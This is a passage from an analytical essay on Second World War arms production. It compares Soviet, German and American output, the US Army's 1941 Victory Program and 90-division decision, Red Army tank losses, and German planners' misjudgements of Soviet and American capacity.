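Wright's formula gives a rough idea of how much long runs could have contributed. Suppose two countries have each built 20,000 tanks, but one has divided them among four times as many types. It has built a quarter as many of each type, which is two fewer doublings of output. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, its latest tank takes 56 per cent more labour than the other country's (1 ÷ 0.8²). At 14 per cent, it takes 35 per cent more. Building fewer types also saves on tools, parts and stoppages, which are not included in this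 calculation. Even so, experience from longer runs explains only a small part of a four-to-one lead in tanks.

Much of the rest must have come from what each country chose to make. The Soviet Union built few warships and, as Harrison points out, hardly any jeeps or military trucks. Germany put great effort into submarines and aircraft.

### Why German output rose so slowly

The older explanation is that Hitler held arms output down because he expected short wars and wanted to protect civilian living standards. It came from economists on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945, and the historian Alan Milward developed it into the theory of a "Blitzkrieg economy" in 1965.

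Few specialists now defend the older theory that the German government tried to spare its civilians. Overy sets out the evidence against it in his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison. German military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938/39 to 56 billion in 1940/41, and consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942. In May 1939, before the war began, 28 per cent of manufacturing workers were filling military orders.

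Historians still disagree about why Germany spent so much and produced so few weapons. Overy blames poor organization and an army that kept interfering with production. Adam Tooze and Lothar Budrass, a historian of the German aircraft industry, deny that inefficiency was the main problem. As Overy summarizes them, they argue that Germany invested heavily in arms capacity in the late 1930s and in 1940 and 1941, and that productivity rose steadily from 1939 as managers and workers gained experience. In their view, output grew after 1942 because of that investment and experience, and Speer deserves little of the credit. Tooze also stresses shortages of materials.

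Scherner and Streb's *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (2016) supports the sceptics about Speer. Its revised figures for German output and productivity show no break in 1942, when he took office. Output expanded continuously in this series, and only 1941 stands out. The paper concludes that Speer and his statisticians manufactured the "miracle" by manipulating the numbers. Harrison's German productivity figures predate this revision, so the fall of a quarter between 1939 and 1941 is less certain than it looks.

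Overy replies that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than Britain, or than the Soviet Union after the invasion, but both countries made more of almost every major class of weapon than Germany did between 1939 and 1942. This is a strong but not decisive objection to explanations based only on materials, because Germany was equipping a much larger army than Britain, and shells and bombs use much metal without adding to the number of tanks or aircraft.

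The two sides are partly answering different questions. Investment and learning explain why German output rose when it did. American experience fits this, since new plants there also took many months to produce much. Overy's argument better explains why Germany made fewer weapons than the Soviet Union from more steel. It is also compatible with the learning explanation, because workers gain less experience with any one weapon when the army keeps changing the design or ordering new types.

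Neither explanation depends on Germany choosing to hold back production. A rival who saw Germany's low output in 1941 as a sign of spare capacity would have been right, but would have misunderstood why that capacity was unused.

### The cost to civilians

The Soviet government gave arms production priority over almost everything else. Between 1940 and 1942 the defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 per cent, and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent. The number of workers in civilian industry fell from 12.4 to 6.4 million. The number in agriculture also fell by half, partly because Germany had occupied some of the best farmland.

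Harrison estimates that output per hour in civilian industry may also have fallen during the war and returned to its pre-war level only in 1944. Workers were tired and hungry, supplies were repeatedly interrupted, and the army and the arms plants had taken many of the most skilled people.

The worst shortage was food. The 1941 grain harvest was two fifths smaller than the previous year's. By November 1941 almost half the population was on rations, but only soldiers and workers in the most dangerous jobs could live on them. Everyone else relied on vegetable plots, factory farms and food markets, where prices in 1943 reached ten times their pre-war level. Over the same period the price of weapons fell by 40 per cent. About a million people died prematurely in Leningrad alone, most of them from hunger during the siege. Across the country, living standards at their lowest were about 40 per cent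 below the pre-war level.

Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, asks why the Soviet economy did not collapse in 1942, as Russia's had in the First World War. He imagines each citizen choosing between serving the war effort and looking after themselves, for instance by deserting or stealing. Serving benefits them only if the country survives, while stealing benefits them at once, and stolen property may be worth even more if the enemy wins and lets people keep it.

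When thieves are few, each new one leaves less for the others to steal and attracts more attention from the police, so theft stays limited. Beyond a certain point, theft encourages more theft because it makes defeat more likely and service therefore less worthwhile, and the war effort collapses.

Harrison thinks the Soviet Union came close to that point. In mid-October 1941, crowds in Moscow rioted and looted because they wrongly believed Stalin had left the city. On some collective farms, peasants secretly agreed how to divide the land when the Germans came. Stalin reduced the rewards of disloyalty by having deserters and thieves shot, and Hitler reduced them by offering ordinary Russians almost nothing. The model is a plausible way to organize these episodes, but Harrison does not test it, and he admits nobody can measure how close the country came to collapse.

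By the winter of 1941 officials understood that arms plants could not survive without a working civilian economy. They first responded with emergency programmes for fuel, metals and the harvest, launching each when a shortage became unbearable. In November 1942 the government put all recruitment of labour under one authority, and in December it created an Operations Bureau to coordinate the economy. Gosplan then returned to something like normal planning.

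By that time munitions output was already close to its wartime peak. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, concludes that better planning in 1943 was more a result of military and economic success than a cause of it. Most of the American surge also happened before the Controlled Materials Plan took effect. But better coordination may have mattered more in the Soviet Union because its economy was much closer to running out of food and fuel.

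### How much Lend-Lease supplied

Harrison estimates that Allied aid added about 5 per cent to the resources available to the Soviet Union in 1942, and about 10 per cent in both 1943 and 1944. His less reliable 1988 figures imply shares of 9, 18 and 17 per cent of net national product for the same three years, but they also show aid roughly doubling after 1942.

Aid cannot explain most of the Soviet surge in weapons, because deliveries became large only in 1943, when Soviet munitions output was already near its ceiling.

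American shipments over the whole war included more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps, about 14,000 aircraft and over four million tons of food, as well as tanks, fuel, metals and railway equipment. The aircraft were a useful addition to the 118,000 combat aircraft Soviet factories built from 1941 to 1945. The trucks and jeeps probably mattered more, because the Soviet Union made few of its own. These deliveries let Soviet industry keep concentrating on weapons.

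The 5 per cent that arrived in 1942 may have been worth more than the larger deliveries that followed. Harrison suggests that the Soviet Union did not produce enough that year to both replace the army's losses and sustain civilians and their equipment. Most of the aid went to the armed forces, but it probably left more food and materials for civilians when many were starving. Stalin told Nikita Khrushchev several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied help.

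## From weapons to trained forces in the field

American munitions output peaked in late 1943, but at the end of that year 60 of the US Army's 90 divisions were still in the United States, according to Matloff's *The 90-Division Gamble*. An American division, the army's basic large fighting unit, had about 15,000 soldiers. Many of the 60 were short of men or equipment, because the Army kept taking soldiers from newer divisions to fill gaps elsewhere and had also equipped French divisions in north-west Africa.

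A tank that has left the factory still needs a crew trained on it, mechanics, spare parts, trucks to bring its fuel, and a unit whose officers know how to use it alongside infantry and aircraft. American tanks also needed a ship and a port. Armies needed more support as they acquired more machines. *Writing the Victory Plan of 1941*, the Army's official study of its main pre-war plan, gives one vehicle for every 37 American soldiers in the First World War and one for every 4.3 by the end of the Second. Tellis and colleagues therefore assess a force's combat proficiency separately from its weapons.

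### The Victory Program

In April 1941 Robert Patterson, the official in charge of Army procurement, asked how much the United States would have to produce to win a war against its probable enemies. Roosevelt asked the Army and Navy a similar question in July and later set a deadline of 10 September. The Army assigned its share to Albert Wedemeyer, an infantry major who had spent two years at the German army's war college.

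Wedemeyer decided he could not estimate the number of tanks until he knew what sort of army would use them. The army depended on the strategy, and the strategy depended on what the country wanted from the war. Nobody in Washington could tell him that, so he drafted a statement of aims himself, and Stimson approved it. The aims were to fight beside Britain to eliminate totalitarianism from Europe, and to deny Japan undisputed control of the western Pacific.

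He then studied the major wars since the seventeenth century to estimate how many people the country could spare. He concluded that a country could put about 10 per cent of its people into uniform without serious harm to its economy, though he later said of this rule, "I stuck my neck out." For roughly 140 million Americans, the limit was 14 million, with 12 million more likely. The Navy wanted 4 million, and his final plan gave the Army 8.8 million, including just over 2 million for its air forces.

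The number needed to beat Germany was much higher. Wedemeyer expected American troops to face 400 to 500 Axis divisions in Europe, and planners normally wanted twice the enemy's strength before attacking. That called for 700 to 900 Allied divisions, or about 25 million men. As a worst case, he assumed the Soviet Union would be effectively out of the war by July 1943, and he thought Britain could provide only a million fully equipped soldiers for Europe. The United States could not make up the difference, so he relied on tanks, trucks and command of the air to make a smaller force sufficient. His plan had 215 divisions (Matloff gives 213), 122 of them armoured or mechanized.

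The planners thought the Army could not begin major operations overseas before about July 1943. It first had to build training camps, and it could not call up the workers building them. In the autumn of 1941 no more than 15 per cent of American industry was on defence work. The merchant ships then available, about 855,000 gross tons, could carry only 50,000 men with their equipment and 90 days of supplies. Moving the whole planned force would take about 7 million tons of shipping, or 1,000 ships, and supplying it overseas would take about 10 million tons, or 1,500 ships. The planners allowed two years to build those ships, roughly the time they allowed for raising and training the divisions.

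That date was a fair guide to when large offensives could begin, since American and British troops landed in Sicily in July 1943. The invasion of France followed in June 1944, four years after the German victory there set off American rearmament.

Wedemeyer was also close on the total size of the Army, which eventually had about 8 million people, but he was badly wrong about how many divisions it could form.

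| Type of division | Planned in 1941 | Formed |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured | 61 | 16 |
| Mechanized | 61 | 0 |
| Infantry | 54 | 66 |
| Mountain | 10 | 1 |
| Airborne | 7 | 5 |
| Cavalry | 4 | 2 |

The planned figures in the table add up to 197 divisions. The other 18 were for defending the Americas and outlying possessions, or would come from separate battalions in reserve.

Wedemeyer's main error was underestimating the number of support troops. He used the Army's standard ratio of one support soldier for each soldier in a division, so a division of 15,000 would take 30,000 men in all. The actual worldwide figure was about 60,000, so an army of a given size could form only half as many divisions. He had planned to save men by using more machines, but he overlooked how many men it would take to support the machines.

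Much of the change in division types came about because mechanized divisions took up too much space on ships, and because Lend-Lease met the Allies' demand for tanks with many of the vehicles those divisions would have used. Wedemeyer later remarked that his original plan would have turned the battlefield into a hopeless traffic jam.

The plan also made no provision for replacing casualties. In heavy combat, a division's infantry regiments typically suffered casualties equal to their full strength about every three months. The Army had too few divisions to rotate, so it kept them at the front and sent in new soldiers one at a time. Many joined units of strangers who were slow to trust them. In 1944 Lieutenant General Jacob Devers warned that troops left in the line for more than 30 to 40 days grew careless, and compared sending them replacements to throwing good money after bad.

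### Why the Army stopped at 90 divisions

For most of 1942 Army planners assumed they would need at least 200 divisions, and one staff estimate that September reached about 350. In January 1943 the target for the year fell to 100. In June a committee of three officers recommended stopping at the 88 that already existed, at least for that year. Two light divisions brought the total to 90, and the Army formed the last of them in August.

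Matloff explains that the planners had to choose so early because a division took a year to train. One that would fight in the summer of 1944 had to exist by the summer of 1943. But the Army did not want to take men out of farms and factories long before ships could carry them to the war. It formed 38 divisions in 1942 and sent 17 overseas, then formed 16 and sent 13 in 1943.

Labour was also scarcer than Wedemeyer had assumed. In late 1942 officials thought the United States could keep only 10.5 million people in uniform, or 7.8 per cent of the population, without serious harm to the economy. Germany had 10.9 per cent of its population in uniform. Procurement cuts after the feasibility dispute had reduced the equipment available for ground forces, and the Army's air arm wanted another 130,000 men for its new long-range bomber, the B-29. The Red Army's success and the prospect of controlling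 the air over Europe made a smaller American army seem less risky.

Stimson was uneasy about the result. On 10 May 1944, less than a month before the invasion of France, he warned Marshall that the Germans had an estimated 56 divisions to defend the country and that the United States would have barely more than that to attack with by the end of the summer. He feared a stalemate in November and suggested forming new divisions at once. Marshall replied that new divisions would take men from the existing ones. Shipping and other supply problems would in any case limit the build-up in Europe to about four divisions a month. Marshall was counting on air superiority, Soviet numbers and the quality of American units.

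Stimson had reason to worry. When the Germans attacked in the Ardennes that December, the Army had to send its last reserve divisions to Europe. By the time Japan surrendered, all 89 remaining divisions were overseas and all but two had been in combat. Matloff doubts that the United States could have succeeded with so few if the Red Army and other allied forces had not held and fought well. The American decision therefore depended on forces that other countries had already fielded.

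### From first delivery to large-scale use

The time between making a weapon and using it in large numbers varied by type. In the table, that time starts at an early delivery of a type that American forces later used widely.

| | Production date | First large-scale American use | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | First M3 tank from the Detroit plant, April 1941 | Landings in North Africa, November 1942 | 19 |
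| Heavy bombers | First flight of the B-17E, September 1941 | Raids on Schweinfurt and Regensburg, August 1943 | 23 |
| Fleet carriers | USS *Essex* enters service, December 1942 | Invasion of the Gilbert Islands, November 1943 | 11 |

These gaps depend on what counts as large-scale use. Counting the raid on Rouen by twelve B-17s in August 1942 would cut the bomber figure to 11 months. Dating the ground war from the invasion of France would raise the first figure to 38 months.

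The carrier gap looks short because much of the work came before delivery. The Navy's contractor laid the keel of the *Essex* in April 1941, the same month Chrysler finished its first tank. Counted from that month, the gap is 31 months. A carrier also enters service as a complete unit with its own crew, although it still needs months of practice with its aircraft.

On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 376 bombers against Schweinfurt and Regensburg and lost 60, because no escort fighter could yet fly the whole way with them. After further heavy losses in October, they suspended deep raids without escorts, and they returned in strength only in February 1944. They had enough bombers to attack Germany in 1943 but could not sustain the raids until a long-range escort fighter was ready.

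Comparing half-way points is better than measuring from the start of production, since the first tank off a line has little military value. On Harrison's fitted curve, American munitions output reached half its ceiling in September 1942. About 30 divisions were overseas at the end of 1943, and 65 at the end of September 1944, including four still on their way. If divisions sailed at an even rate between those dates, half of the final 89 were overseas by late April 1944. On this measure, ground forces lagged about 19 months behind munitions.

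Sending weapons to an army already in the field could shorten the delay. British crews took American M3 tanks into battle in Libya in May 1942, 13 months after the first one left Detroit and six months before American troops landed in North Africa. But this worked only where an ally had trained soldiers to spare. An Army committee concluded in 1943 that arming countries other than Britain and the Soviet Union would not get troops into combat sooner than training Americans.

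### How the Red Army rebuilt itself

The Soviet Union had no ocean to cross and could not wait a year for each division. It called up some five million reservists within days of the invasion. David Glantz and Jonathan House, in *When Titans Clashed* (1995), count 194 new divisions and 84 new brigades by 1 December 1941. The Red Army also moved 97 existing divisions west from other parts of the country. In the same months it lost more than 100 divisions.

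The new divisions were much weaker than American ones. In July 1941 the Red Army cut the official strength of an infantry division by about a quarter, to fewer than 11,000 men, and many divisions had far fewer. It also broke up its large tank formations because it no longer had the tanks or experienced officers to run them, and began to re-create them only in the spring of 1942. When German troops reached the edge of Stalingrad in August 1942, new tanks from the city's tractor factory went straight into the fighting.

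This speed brought enormous loss of life. Russian military historians under General Grigori Krivosheev, who published the standard official count in 1993, found that more than three million members of the Soviet armed forces were killed, captured or missing in each of 1941 and 1942. Their figures for tanks and self-propelled guns show how much new production went into replacing losses.

| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 1942 | 1943 |
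|---|---|---|
| Held at the start of the year | 7,700 | 20,600 |
| Made in Soviet factories | 24,700 | 24,000 |
| Lost | 15,100 | 23,500 |
| Losses as a percentage of output | 61 | 98 |
| Held at the end of the year | 20,600 | 24,400 |

Output minus losses does not quite account for the change in either year. The remaining 3,300 or so came largely from Allied deliveries.

Soviet factories made almost the same number of tanks in both years, but the Red Army's stock grew by 12,900 in 1942 and by only 3,800 in 1943. A larger force that was attacking more often also lost more tanks. If a fairly constant share of the stock is lost each year, the stock eventually stops growing at a level given by:

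tanks held = tanks supplied per year × average life in years

Dividing the average number of tanks the Soviet Union held in 1942 by that year's losses gives an average life of 0.94 years, or about 11 months. The result for 1943 is almost the same. These averages include tanks in reserve and in training units, so a tank at the front usually lasted much less time. The Soviet Union was receiving about 28,000 tanks a year from its own factories and its allies. At that rate of supply and with the same average life, its stock would have levelled off at about 26,000.

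By the same formula, if more skilled crews and commanders had made each tank last twice as long, the Red Army's stock of tanks would have doubled in the long run, just as it would have if factories had doubled their output.

### Different mixes of men and machines

Harrison's figures for munitions per person in uniform, in American dollars at 1944 prices, show how each country's mix of men and machines changed.

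| New munitions per person in uniform ($) | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,400 | 4,200 | 3,700 |
| Britain | 1,500 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,200 |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | – | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Germany | 1,100 | 800 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

In 1942 the United States made almost five times as much military equipment for each person in uniform as the Soviet Union did. This ratio doesn't measure how well armed each country's infantrymen were, because American output included warships, heavy bombers and equipment for allies. It also covers only that year's output, not the stock that forces already held, and much of the Soviet output replaced recent losses.

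The American figure doubled between 1941 and 1942 because factories expanded faster than the armed forces. Between 1942 and 1944 it fell by almost a third, because output more than doubled but the number of people in uniform roughly tripled.

In 1942 Soviet leaders spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany's ratio was only 0.9. They had therefore not chosen to fight with cheap soldiers and few machines. Harrison explains that Soviet weapons were expensive compared with a conscript's pay, so this spending bought only slightly more equipment per soldier than Germany had.

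A large stock of equipment can also sit idle. In a chapter for Broadberry and Harrison's 2020 collection, the historian David Edgerton notes that in 1943 the British army had more than twice as many tanks as the whole German army, although the British army was smaller and did less fighting.

### What production can explain

Goldsmith claimed that production won the war, but in the passage Harrison quotes, he allows that something else may have saved the Allies from defeat in the early years. He credits their later victory to their ability to make "vastly more" munitions than the Axis.

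The historian Phillips O'Brien agrees that equipment decided the war but thinks most accounts are wrong about where it had its effect. According to his chapter in the same collection, German ground forces received only about a third of German munitions output. In July 1944 aircraft made up 48 per cent of the total, and tanks and other armoured vehicles less than 8 per cent. The United States, Britain and Japan each devoted at least 70 per cent of their munitions output to weapons for the air and sea war.

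O'Brien argues that the Allies destroyed most Axis equipment before it reached a battlefield. Attacks on shipping and railways kept raw materials from the factories, and bombing damaged the factories. German aircraft output in the second half of 1943 was 10 per cent below what planners had expected. Many aircraft crashed on the way to the front because of undertrained pilots or hidden faults. At times Japan lost up to twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

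Land battles destroyed little equipment by comparison. O'Brien puts German armour losses at Kursk at about 0.2 per cent of annual output. He must mean the output of all munitions by value, since 0.2 per cent of Germany's 1943 tank production would be only about 20 tanks. If armour made up 5 to 8 per cent of munitions output, the losses were still only about 3 or 4 per cent of a year's tank production.

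His argument is much stronger for 1943 and 1944 than for the earlier years. He links the German army's catastrophic defeats to the summer of 1943, when Germany moved fighters home to defend its cities. But the Red Army had already stopped the Germans at Moscow and destroyed one of their armies at Stalingrad. Counting equipment by value also gives little weight to trained soldiers, whom Germany was losing mainly in the east and could not replace as easily as tanks.

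Overy puts more weight on how well each side fought. He argues that the Allies still had to learn to turn their economic strength into effective forces, and that their success was far from certain in 1942. The Red Army's record in 1941 is good evidence for this view. The army had about 22,600 tanks when Germany invaded, several times as many as the invaders had, and it lost 20,500 by the end of the year. Many had broken down or run out of fuel, and their crews often had little training and no radio. More production alone would not have solved these problems.

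Beckley gives a more economic explanation of fighting quality. He compared attackers' casualties with defenders' in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, and found that the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. After he controlled for development, neither culture nor education made a clear difference, and democracy seemed to make armies fight slightly worse. He suggests that richer countries make more reliable equipment and can better afford the training and maintenance it requires.

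The war in the east partly fits this finding, since Germany was much richer per head than the Soviet Union and its forces inflicted far more casualties than they suffered. But the casualty ratio measures only an army's quality, and Germany lost because the Red Army was larger and better able to replace its losses. Economic development also cannot explain why the Red Army improved. The Soviet economy shrank under the invasion, yet the army that surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad was far more capable than the one that had lost most of its tanks in 1941. Overy's emphasis on learning to fight explains the improvement better.

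## What German planners expected of Soviet and American production

German planners underestimated both the Soviet Union and the United States, but in different ways. They expected the Soviet state to collapse before its industry could affect the war. They knew that the United States had enormous latent power but expected to win in Europe before it could convert that power into military forces.

### The size of the Red Army

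Before the invasion, German intelligence believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had over 5 million. Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, treats this underestimate as part of a larger failure, because the whole plan assumed that the Soviet government would fall after one great defeat near the frontier.

| | German expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet soldiers | 2 million | Over 5 million on 22 June 1941 |
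| Soviet divisions | About 200 | 401 on 1 August 1941, after losing 46 |
| Soviet reserves | Too few to replace the frontier armies | 144 new divisions by 1 August |
| Length of the campaign | 11 to 14 weeks | Nearly four years |

The German estimate of Soviet military manpower was badly out of date. Harrison counts more than 4 million people in Soviet uniform by 1940, twice the number the Germans had estimated.

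German intelligence greatly underestimated the size of the Red Army but overestimated the number of Soviet units near the frontier by 30 to 50 per cent. Both errors made the invasion plan look better than it was, because a few encirclements could have destroyed a small army that stood mostly near the border.

Megargee blames these errors partly on how the German staff worked and partly on the difficulty of gathering intelligence inside the Soviet Union. Where the generals lacked information, they relied on recent wars, including their own victory over France. Stalin had killed, jailed or dismissed tens of thousands of senior officers, and the Red Army had performed badly in Poland in 1939 and at first in Finland. The generals paid less attention to how quickly Soviet officers learned from their mistakes and went on to beat the Finns.

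German planners also relied on prejudice. Most considered the Soviet population racially inferior and the Soviet state rotten. Megargee finds no other explanation for why officers who served one dictatorship assumed another would be so fragile.

### Estimates of Soviet arms output

The Germans knew more about Soviet factories than about Soviet divisions. In January 1941 Foreign Armies East, the army's intelligence department for the Soviet Union, printed 2,000 copies of a handbook on the Soviet war economy. Military Review, a popular military history site, describes a copy in a Russian archive. The analysts listed 452 plants, but they counted large ones more than once. The Kirov plant in Leningrad appears four times because it made four kinds of weapon. For many plants the analysts gave the number of workers and the monthly output, and for some the output Soviet planners wanted in wartime.

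The German planners' newest data came from 1938. An article in Military Review speculates that they had an agent in the Soviet defence industry ministry and that the Soviet authorities arrested this agent in 1939, but its only evidence is the lack of later data.

The German analysts appear from the handbook to have missed Soviet industry's capacity to grow, but they overstated its current output only for some items. Compared with actual Soviet production in 1939, their estimates were much too high for tanks, ammunition, gunpowder and small-calibre guns, and too low for rifles, rifle cartridges and heavy artillery. The handbook describes the position on 1 January 1941, so the 1939 figures are a year out of date. This makes little difference for tanks, since Soviet tank output hardly changed between 1939 and 1940.

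The second half is better supported, though by evidence from the war rather than from the handbook, which listed plants and their output. Soviet industry made about 230 tanks a month in 1940 and about 2,060 in 1942, nine times as many. An analyst who doubled the true 1940 rate would still have underestimated the 1942 rate by a factor of more than four. The wartime targets for individual plants were a clue to this hidden capacity, but they dated from 1937, and Military Review does not report any attempt to add them up into a forecast.

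The site also argues that the handbook encouraged the invasion. By the analysts' figures, Germany was making more than twice as many medium and heavy artillery shells as the Soviet Union, so German artillery could be expected to win even with fewer guns. But the writer infers this motive from the numbers alone. Megargee attributes the generals' confidence to their belief that the Red Army was incompetent and the Soviet regime weak, and barely mentions shells.

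### Why the factories further east seemed irrelevant

Germany captured 147 of the 452 plants, about a third. The planners had expected to take many more, including those in Leningrad and Moscow. General Erich Marcks, who drafted one of the first invasion plans in August 1940, judged that the eastern industrial regions were not yet productive enough to make up for the loss of the western ones. Under Hitler's invasion directive of December 1940, the air force could, if necessary, bomb the last of those eastern regions, in the Urals, once the army had reached the Volga.

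On 3 July 1941 Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say Germany had won the campaign within fourteen days. In the same entry he wrote that the next task was to seize the enemy's centres of production before the Soviets could raise new armies from their enormous industry and manpower. Halder therefore understood that the Soviet Union had great latent power, but he assumed the country would have no time to convert it.

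The planners needed that assumption because they could not supply a longer war. In *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, a review of Adam Tooze's book on the Nazi economy, Gordon (2008) says perhaps the book's most important insight is that the German supply system could not support an advance of more than about 500 kilometres. Over that distance, the fuel trucks burned as much as they could deliver. Hitler counted on the Red Army collapsing before the advance reached that limit, although the objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the starting line. An estimate of Soviet factory output in 1942 would have been useful only in a longer war, which Germany had not equipped itself to fight.

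General Georg Thomas ran the economic office of the armed forces high command. His staff warned about shortages of fuel and rubber, but his main memorandum on the invasion of the Soviet Union, dated 13 February 1941, dealt largely with what Germany could take. Thomas concluded that conquest would bring relief in food and raw materials within months, provided that the army captured stocks intact, seized the Caucasus oilfields undamaged and solved the transport problem. Those were demanding conditions, and Germany met none of them fully. Readers who already wanted the invasion could accept his conclusion without considering whether the conditions were likely to be met.

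### When German leaders saw their mistake

On 11 August 1941, seven weeks into the invasion, Halder wrote that Germany had underestimated the Russian colossus. His staff had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360, which was still about a tenth too low. He thought many of the new divisions were poorly armed and badly led, but he wrote that "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen".

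Tooze quotes this entry to show that the Germans already knew they were fighting for their lives. Megargee's account suggests that Halder's doubt was brief. The high command's opinion went back and forth for months.

| 1941 | Who | View |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Halder | Germany has in effect won the campaign |
| 23 July | Halder | The army will reach the Volga by early October and the Caucasus oil region a month later |
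| 6 August | Walter Warlimont, armed forces high command | The army will not reach its final objectives this year |
| 11 August | Halder | Germany has underestimated the Soviet Union |
| 5 October | Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer | The last great Soviet collapse is about to happen |
| 24 October | Wagner | The war will not end this year |
| 7 November | Hitler | The farthest objectives are out of reach in 1941 |

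Wagner was optimistic in October after the encirclement at Kiev, where the Germans took more than 600,000 prisoners, but grew pessimistic after the autumn mud set in. German leaders seem to have revised their forecasts after each battle and change in the weather, with little sign that they reconsidered Soviet production. Halder's diary also requires some caution as evidence, because he edited it heavily after the war, when he had good reason to want to look clear-sighted.

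On 4 June 1942, Hitler told Gustaf Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, that the Germans had not known how monstrously the Soviet Union had armed itself. He said that if one of his generals had told him a state could have 35,000 tanks, he would have called the man mad. He also complained that German weapons were fair-weather weapons, designed for a war in the west. Hitler was visiting Finland for Mannerheim's 75th birthday, and a Finnish radio engineer secretly recorded part of their conversation. Bernd Wegner published a transcript in the *Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte* (1993).

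As an example, Hitler described a tank factory in Ukraine, planned for more than 60,000 workers, and said the Germans had had no idea it existed. Wegner thinks he meant Kramatorsk. If so, Hitler was wrong about what his army knew. The analysts who compiled the January 1941 handbook had listed the Kramatorsk works, with monthly capacities for mortars and anti-aircraft guns, and had noted that it made armoured vehicles. Their data were old, and Hitler may not have seen the handbook, although 2,000 copies were in circulation.

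Hitler's figure of 35,000 tanks is not reliable either. The Soviet Union had about 23,200 at the start of the invasion, of which perhaps 14,700 were ready for combat. Five months before he spoke to Mannerheim, Hitler had told the same story at dinner with a figure of 10,000. That number matches an estimate that the tank general Heinz Guderian had published in 1937. Guderian writes in his memoirs that Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed that estimate. Hitler told Mannerheim the opposite, that knowing the truth would have made him more determined to attack.

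According to Wegner, Hitler was so frank because excuses would not have worked on Mannerheim, who had served for thirty years as an officer of the tsar and had fought the Red Army. Wegner adds that admitting the mistake let Hitler present the Soviet threat as even greater than he had thought, both to justify the invasion and to warn the Finns against seeking a separate peace. The Finnish historian Ohto Manninen told DW, the German broadcaster, that Hitler wanted to keep Finland in the war. The recording shows that by 1942 Hitler was willing to admit he had misjudged Soviet armaments, but it is weaker evidence of what he had believed a year earlier.

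### What Berlin knew about the United States

In December 1937 the German ambassador in Washington, Hans-Heinrich Dieckhoff, warned that the United States would give up its passivity and side with Britain in any conflict that threatened Britain's existence. His colleague Hans Thomsen repeated the warning in September 1938 and compared the situation with 1917. *Der Faktor Amerika in Hitlers Strategie 1938–1941* (Hillgruber, 1966) quotes both reports.

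Halder, too, seemed very disturbed by the thought of American resources backing Germany's enemies, according to a telegram from an American diplomat who met him privately in Berlin in April 1939. The telegram, in the GHDI (1939) collection of German historical documents, is better evidence than Hermann Göring's interview with Major Kenneth Hechler just after the war. Göring claimed that he had always thought American economic potential unusually great and had told Hitler that he saw it as his duty to keep America out, but he was a prisoner by then and had every reason to say so.

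According to Hillgruber, Hitler rated America's strength highly as potential but not as a present force, and he thought the country would reach the height of its power only around 1980. He expected a later generation of Germans to fight it for supremacy. He saw his own task as giving them a large enough base, by conquering continental Europe and then acquiring African colonies and an ocean-going fleet.

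Friedrich von Boetticher, the German military attaché in Washington from 1933, made much the same distinction. After the war, critics accused him of misjudging American productive potential and misleading Hitler with cheerful reports. Alfred Beck disputes this in his biography, *Hitler's Ambivalent Attaché* (2005). According to Open Library's summary of the book, Beck finds that Boetticher's reports differed strikingly from what his critics claimed.

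The historian Dennis Showalter, in a review reprinted by the bookseller Powell's, agrees that Boetticher understood American military problems very well and deeply respected the country's untapped potential. But he believed the United States could not win a short war. Showalter thinks this belief contributed to Hitler's conviction that the Americans would arrive too late this time.

Both historians could be right, because even an accurate report from Boetticher could have had this effect. The American army was small and badly equipped in 1940, and American war production had barely begun. A reader who wanted to avoid war would have seen a rival with huge potential and very little ready for use as a reason for caution, but Hitler was already at war and took it as a reason to act quickly.

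### Hitler's timetable

On 31 July 1940 Hitler told his commanders that Britain was still fighting because it hoped for help from Russia and America. He argued that destroying the Soviet Union would end the hope of Russian help. It would also make American help less likely, because Japan would become so much stronger in Asia that the United States would have to turn towards the Pacific. On 17 December, the day before he signed the invasion directive, he told Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, that Germany had to settle everything on the continent in 1941, since the United States would be able to intervene from 1942.

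This is an example of a closing window, the belief that a rival's growing strength makes it better to act now than later. Hillgruber argues that fear of American intervention did much to set the pace of Hitler's campaigns. In a memorandum from the autumn of 1940, a Luftwaffe major, Sigismund von Falkenstein, was already discussing a war against the United States at a later date. Prosecutors presented the memorandum at Nuremberg, and it appears in the trial record (PHDN, 1945).

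The forecast date of 1942 was reasonable. By that autumn American munitions output had reached half its peak and American troops were landing in North Africa. But the main force came much later than Hitler feared, since sustained bombing deep into Germany and the invasion of France did not begin until 1944.

American industry was affecting the war before 1942, well before an American army could. Gordon reports that Britain had received 5,000 American aircraft by the end of 1941, while Germany had obtained 78 from France and the Netherlands. He also repeats Tooze's calculation that the first Lend-Lease appropriation, in March 1941, equalled two full years of German arms production. That looks high, since the $7 billion appropriation was about 14 months of German output on Goldsmith's estimates, and much of it paid for food and materials. American industry would also take a long time to turn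 the money into goods.

Harry Yeide, who has studied Axis views of the United States, is more critical of German intelligence. According to Miskimon's review of his book, the Germans had little useful information about America when they declared war. They reused estimates from 1918 of how fast the Americans could train soldiers and ship them overseas, although those estimates had already proved wrong once. This was certainly careless, but it probably mattered less than it sounds, because the American army took longer to reach France in force in the second war than in the first. Hitler made larger mistakes about how much the United States would produce and whether Germany would still be fighting in Russia when the Americans came.

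The second of these was more damaging because the timetable allowed Germany only one year to defeat the Soviet Union. If German forces had reached the Volga in autumn 1941, an American army landing in 1943 or 1944 would have faced most of the German army. Germany's strategy was built on a fairly good forecast for America, but it also depended on a very bad one for the Soviet Union.

### Why Germany declared war on the United States

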